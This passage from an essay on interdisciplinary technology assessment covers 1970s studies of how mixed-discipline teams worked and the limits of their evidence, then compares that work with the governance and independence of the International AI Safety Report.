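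The interviews show where distant fields clashed. One project leader dismissed the study of social effects as "dreaming". Social scientists were often junior members of their teams, which made it harder for them to object. Several economists would not extend their analysis to things without a price, and one subcontractor refused to make any projection beyond the existing data. AI researchers now have similar disputes about evidence. University departments were the worst setting for joint work, and some participants had trouble getting permanent posts because their departments did not count the work.

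The evidence for these patterns is limited. The two readers' scores correlated at 0.64, so they often differed. Reports that scored well for integration also scored well for depth, which could mean that integration doesn't require sacrificing depth, or that readers who liked a report scored it higher on everything. The researchers built a causal model with leadership at its centre but acknowledged that other models would also fit the data. They recommended a core team of three to five people, yet the highest score for any team size, 4.50, came from the only team of eight.

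Most importantly, they measured whether a report was well integrated, not whether anybody used it. They cite a survey in which 80 per cent of people who produced or used technology assessments called an interdisciplinary approach essential or very useful. That is a good reason to think clients want integration, but it does not show that integrated reports influence decisions more.

### Teams in the laboratory

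The same group also ran experiments, reported in *Experimental technology assessment* (Chubin, Rossini and colleagues, 1979). They recruited two teams of five from universities in Atlanta. Each had a physicist, an economist, a sociologist or anthropologist, and two specialists in the study of systems. The teams met three times for about four hours and assessed small-scale solar power, a composting toilet and the four-day working week. For each session the experimenters told the teams to use group learning, a shared model or negotiation.

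The teams drifted towards group learning whatever their instructions. They found negotiation hardest, and one team resisted it even after an experimenter stepped in. Members were polite and played down their own expertise to keep the group together. At the end of each session they divided up the writing, and the reports were less integrated than the conversations. Whoever led a session organised the others and contributed fewer ideas until somebody else took over.

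A separate group of four professors ranked ten disciplines by "intellectual stature", a term the experimenters left undefined. They put physics, chemistry and mathematics in the top tier; economics, biology and electrical engineering in the second; and anthropology, political science, psychology and psychiatry in the third. When they chose a different standard, such as usefulness to humanity, they willingly reversed the order. An assessment team that never discusses its standard may give an engineer's figures more weight than a sociologist's doubts without anyone having decided to do so.

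These sessions show how mixed teams behave, but not whether they assess technology better than other teams. No single-field team did the same tasks, and the published findings include no measure of how accurate or useful the reports were. The researchers did not claim that their results would hold outside the laboratory. The 24 funded projects and the 18 congressional reports had no single-field comparison either. The evidence for joint assessment therefore comes mostly from case studies, participants' accounts of their own work, and institutions that lasted long enough to leave records.

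### The International AI Safety Report

The closest present-day counterpart to the congressional office's studies is a regular international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Governments backed the review after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, and the second in February 2026. The senior advisers to the first edition included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson as well as prominent computer scientists.

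Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated an advisory panel. The writers had full control of the content, so no government could veto any of it. They describe disagreements instead of seeking a compromise. The first edition, for example, reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, while others thought it likely. The writers make no policy recommendations. In these respects they work much like the congressional office, whose staff took advice from a panel but decided the content themselves.

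The office answered questions from committees, which often had legislation in mind, whereas the AI report addresses every participating government and cannot fit its evidence to one country's bill. The AI report is also quicker. Its writers added two shorter updates in late 2025 because the technology was changing too fast for a yearly edition.

Governments have discussed the report at their AI summits, and researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 based their list of priorities for AI safety research on it. Both would count as impact by TAMI's definition, since people learned something and some of them acted. Neither shows that the report changed a government's decision. A minister who reads it before voting on an AI law will probably have read company briefings and newspaper articles too.
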